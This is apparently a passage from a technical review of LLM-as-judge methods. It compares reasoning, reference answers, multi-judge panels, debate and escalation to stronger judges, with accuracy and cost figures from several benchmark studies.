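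Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on JudgeBench with the bare prompt and with the Arena-Hard prompt, which makes the judge answer the question before it compares the candidates. The score rose from 50.86% (178 of 350 pairs) to 56.57% (198 pairs). GPT-4o gained ten pairs in knowledge, six in reasoning and five in mathematics, and lost one in coding.

Better reasoning may explain only part of this gain. The Arena-Hard prompt allows ties, so the judge gets credit for one correct choice and one tie, whereas the bare prompt requires two correct choices. The result also comes from a 2024 model without built-in reasoning, which could not otherwise work out an answer before giving its verdict.

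### Built-in reasoning

Tan and colleagues also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it replies, with the Arena-Hard prompt at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 70.57% at low effort, 76.57% at medium and 80.86% at high. The model and the prompt stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence for the value of reasoning than a comparison between two models.

The extra effort helped most where the judge had steps to work through. Moving from low to high effort raised o3-mini's score from 69.4% to 89.8% on the reasoning pairs and from 83.3% to 100% on the coding pairs. On the knowledge pairs, where longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, the score rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%.

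In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning with several additions that seem to need less compute. They used small Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and showed them every RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives results for the largest, Qwen3-4B, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, with compute relative to the plain call without reasoning.

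| Addition | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three calls, combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Built-in reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning added 10.5 points with 1.82 times the compute, while seven worked examples added 4.5 points with 8.16 times. The examples take more compute because the model has to read all of them again with every pair. These figures don't measure price or waiting time, however. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, which takes longer than reading the same number of tokens, and providers charge for it.

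The results differ widely between categories. On ordinary chat, Qwen3-4B was already right on 95.1% of the pairs, and reasoning added one point. Reasoning added 19 points both on difficult chat and on mathematics and code. On safety, a rubric did better than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because those pairs depend on a policy about what to refuse, which the model can't derive by thinking longer. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, benefited only on some tasks. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 19 points both on ordinary chat and on mathematics and code, but it stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety.

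Reasoning reduced some biases too. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict after the two answers switched places on 91.3% of pairs with reasoning and 83.4% without. On pairs where another model had lengthened the worse answer, reasoning raised the consistency score from 73.9 to 83.5. The gain was only two points when labels named the source of an answer, and on difficult chat examples those labels affected the judge slightly more with reasoning than without.

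### Small reasoning judges on code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of programs, program repairs and software tests. One answer in each pair was correct, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chose correctly 65.6% of the time. Two judges with 70 billion parameters, trained specifically for judging but without built-in reasoning, scored 56.0% and 56.4%.

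The general-purpose models all received a prompt to write their own solution first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no built-in reasoning, still reached only 59.1%, so asking for reasoning in the prompt did not make up for the lack of training to reason. Extra training for judging did not always help either. RM-R1-32B scored 62.6%, about five points below the reasoning model its developers started from.

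Small reasoning judges can still be unreliable. On software tests, Qwen3-8B was right only 54.1% of the time. For some judges, accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. This position bias matters most when a judge picks one program from several. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs. But on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason preferred the correct one to every incorrect alternative in only 29.9% of cases, compared with 37.2% for Qwen3-14B. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to AceReason's stronger position bias. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that renaming variables and adding misleading comments also made every judge unstable.

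### Reference answers

A judge given a correct reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, 6 when asked for reasoning, and 3 when given references. GPT-4 had written those references itself, in separate calls that did not include the two answers. With only 20 cases, the difference between 6 and 3 could be due to chance.

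A model also wrote the references in the Qwen3 study, and nobody had to check them against an answer key. They raised Qwen3-4B's average by 6.2 points, but they lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 57.1% and Qwen3-1.7B's on safety from 71.6% to 67.9%. Some of these references may have been wrong or unsuitable, or the small judges may have been unable to use them. Jayarao and colleagues note that the method depends on the quality of the references, but they did not test it with deliberately wrong references.

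A wrong reference could do more harm than a missing one. If the reference for the months question is 90 days, the judge will probably choose the flat answer, which matches it, in both orders and with high confidence. Neither swapping the answers nor repeating the call would reveal the error.

Whether unreliable references are still worth using depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs without a reference, 95% with a correct one and 20% with a wrong one. If a share r of the references is wrong, its accuracy is

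0.95(1 − r) + 0.20r

This exceeds 0.80 only if r is below 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reference helps a strong judge less. A judge that is right 92% of the time without references would benefit from them only if fewer than 4% were wrong.

References that the judge writes itself tend to be wrong on the same questions that the judge gets wrong. Open-ended questions have no single right answer. A reference blog post about Hawaii is one good post among many, and a judge that rewards similarity to it may penalise a better one.

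### Votes from several judges

If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6%. If they all err on the same pairs, the majority is still right on 80%, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy. Repeated calls to one judge mostly err on the same pairs, which fits the 0.9-point gain Qwen3-4B got from three calls. Developers hope that errors are closer to independent when the judges come from different companies.

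Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families labelled sentence pairs, for instance by deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of judges, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

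k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, while judges with the same error rates but independent errors should have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%. On the other two language datasets, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 main items, they were wrong on 29 of them.

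A panel is still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust, because identifying the best judge requires gold labels and the average judge on the main dataset was right on only 67.5% of the items. People also often disagree on these items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people happened to reject. But human annotators, measured in the same way, amounted to 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the shared errors.

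Very different kinds of judge can also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV, which returns only probabilities, with three models that reason before they answer. The judges rated single answers against rubrics. On a sample of 84 errors that JEV made with high confidence, the other three repeated its wrong rating in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters disagreed on many of these items, which may explain part of the overlap. A vote among the judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

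Even large panels can often disagree with human voters. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), the majority of 17 judges contradicted the human label on 34% of Chatbot Arena pairs. Much of this disagreement probably reflects taste, since a single Arena vote is a noisy label. To find panel decisions that were safer to accept, Ba and colleagues kept the half of the pairs with the least divided votes, which had an error rate of 25.2%. Choosing pairs by a score that also used the judges' probabilities and their sensitivity to answer order lowered it to 19.5%.

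Panels make verdicts slightly more consistent. Feng and colleagues combined three strong judges and measured how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. On their hard set, the best member changed its verdict on 25.0% of pairs and the panel on 24.5%. With three weaker judges, the figures were 41.5% for the best member and 40.0% for the panel. These gains are small for three times as many calls, and they do not directly measure accuracy.

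### Discussion between judges

In ChatEval, several copies of a model take on roles such as critic or scientist and discuss the two answers before giving a verdict. ChatEval scored 34.00% on JudgeBench, far below GPT-4o's 50.86% with the bare prompt and not far above the 25% expected from coin tosses. ChatEval also uses its own prompts and roles, so the discussion alone may not have caused the low score.

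Feng and colleagues make a closer comparison by testing the same model with and without ChatEval. For Qwen3-4B, ChatEval's discussion raised the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. Fewer rounds, a different role and simultaneous speaking did not bring the results back to the single judge's level.

Discussion appeared to reduce conflicts only for Qwen3-30B on the hard set, from 64.9% to 51.8%, and even that improvement depends on the baseline. The same study's main results give this model a conflict rate of 41.3% on that set without discussion, and by that baseline discussion made it less consistent too.

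A more limited form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the strong model defended its solution unopposed. In the other, a critic could agree or disagree with it.

In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points under the main prompts. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and the gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer incorrect ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

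Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so an evaluator could get most of the benefit from one independent critique. Five pairings are too few to establish when a critic helps. The judges also assessed one solution at a time, so a critic that comments on two answers might have a different effect.

### Escalation to a stronger judge

An evaluator can also reserve the expensive judge for difficult pairs. Li and colleagues passed a pair to GPT-6 whenever JEV's confidence was below a threshold. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically takes 0.15 seconds for each, while GPT-6 at low reasoning effort costs $12.18 per 1,000 and takes 1.89 seconds.

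The table shows results on pairs the researchers had not used to set the threshold. The last two rows come from a live test on new material. PPE is another set of pairs with checkable answers. The fee is relative to the fee for using GPT-6 on every pair.

| Pairs | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
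| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Escalation saved most of the fee on RewardBench, where JEV was already as accurate as GPT-6, but very little on the hardest pairs, where JEV was rarely confident. Escalation can be more accurate than the stronger judge alone, but only if the cheaper judge keeps and correctly decides some pairs that the stronger judge would get wrong. If both judges make the same mistake on a pair, escalating it adds to the fee without correcting the verdict.

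The two studies of JEV seem to conflict on this point. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, and that escalation from JEV to their three main judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the most favourable thresholds. But on JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. The difference in tasks could explain this. A stronger model can work out a checkable answer that JEV missed, but it can't work out how a particular group of people rated an essay by reasoning more. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked only at JEV's most confident errors, while the 75 include many that JEV made with low confidence.

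Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples from the task where it will be used. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 from 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the system scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol alone because it accepted too many of JEV's verdicts. For free-form responses without a reference text, no threshold would have worked, since JEV's confidence was no higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones.

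### When one bare call is enough

JEV is a useful stand-in for the bare call because it returns a verdict without writing anything first. Across several benchmarks, it did about as well as GPT-6 when a judge could pick the better answer just by reading the text. It was right 86.1% of the time on chat quality, compared with 83.9% for GPT-6, and 96.5% of the time on refusals of harmful requests, compared with 94.5%. It was less accurate than GPT-6 when a judge had to work something out, by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

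Whether a judge needs to work through several steps can vary within the same subject. When a bug was visible in the code, both judges found the better program at least 99% of the time. On contest problems, where they had to trace what the program would do, JEV was 21 points behind the other judge. Adding up the days in March, April and May takes one short sum, which a strong model can do without writing it down. Counting the days between two dates 24 years apart takes several steps, and a bare call gives an ordinary chat model no room to write them out.

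Difficulty matters in a similar way. Li and colleagues sorted items by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. On items that all 13 got right, JEV and GPT-6 scored 99.8% and 99.7%. On items that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, and many of those items had questionable labels. The stronger judge was worth its price only on the items in between.

That middle range moves as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests with built-in reasoning off or minimal, so more reasoning can add little, although the judge could probably still write some analysis before its verdict. GPT-5.4 may gain more from reasoning. It scored about ten points higher when Li and colleagues let it reason at low effort than it did in Norman and colleagues' tests, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

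A bare call with the answers in random order is often good enough for ranking systems over many questions, if its errors don't favour one system. Errors matter more when the judge is choosing an answer for a particular user or rewarding a model during training. In those cases, a reasoning judge or a verified reference is worth using when comparing the two answers requires deriving the correct one.

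An evaluator who is unsure whether an addition to the bare call improves accuracy can test it cheaply by collecting gold labels only for the pairs on which the two methods disagree, since they are equally accurate on the rest. Suppose a bare call and a reasoning judge disagree on 40 of 500 pairs, and human labelers side with the reasoning judge on 28 and with the bare call on 12. The reasoning judge is then correct on 16 more pairs, a gain of 3.2 percentage points, and the evaluator can decide whether that is worth the price.
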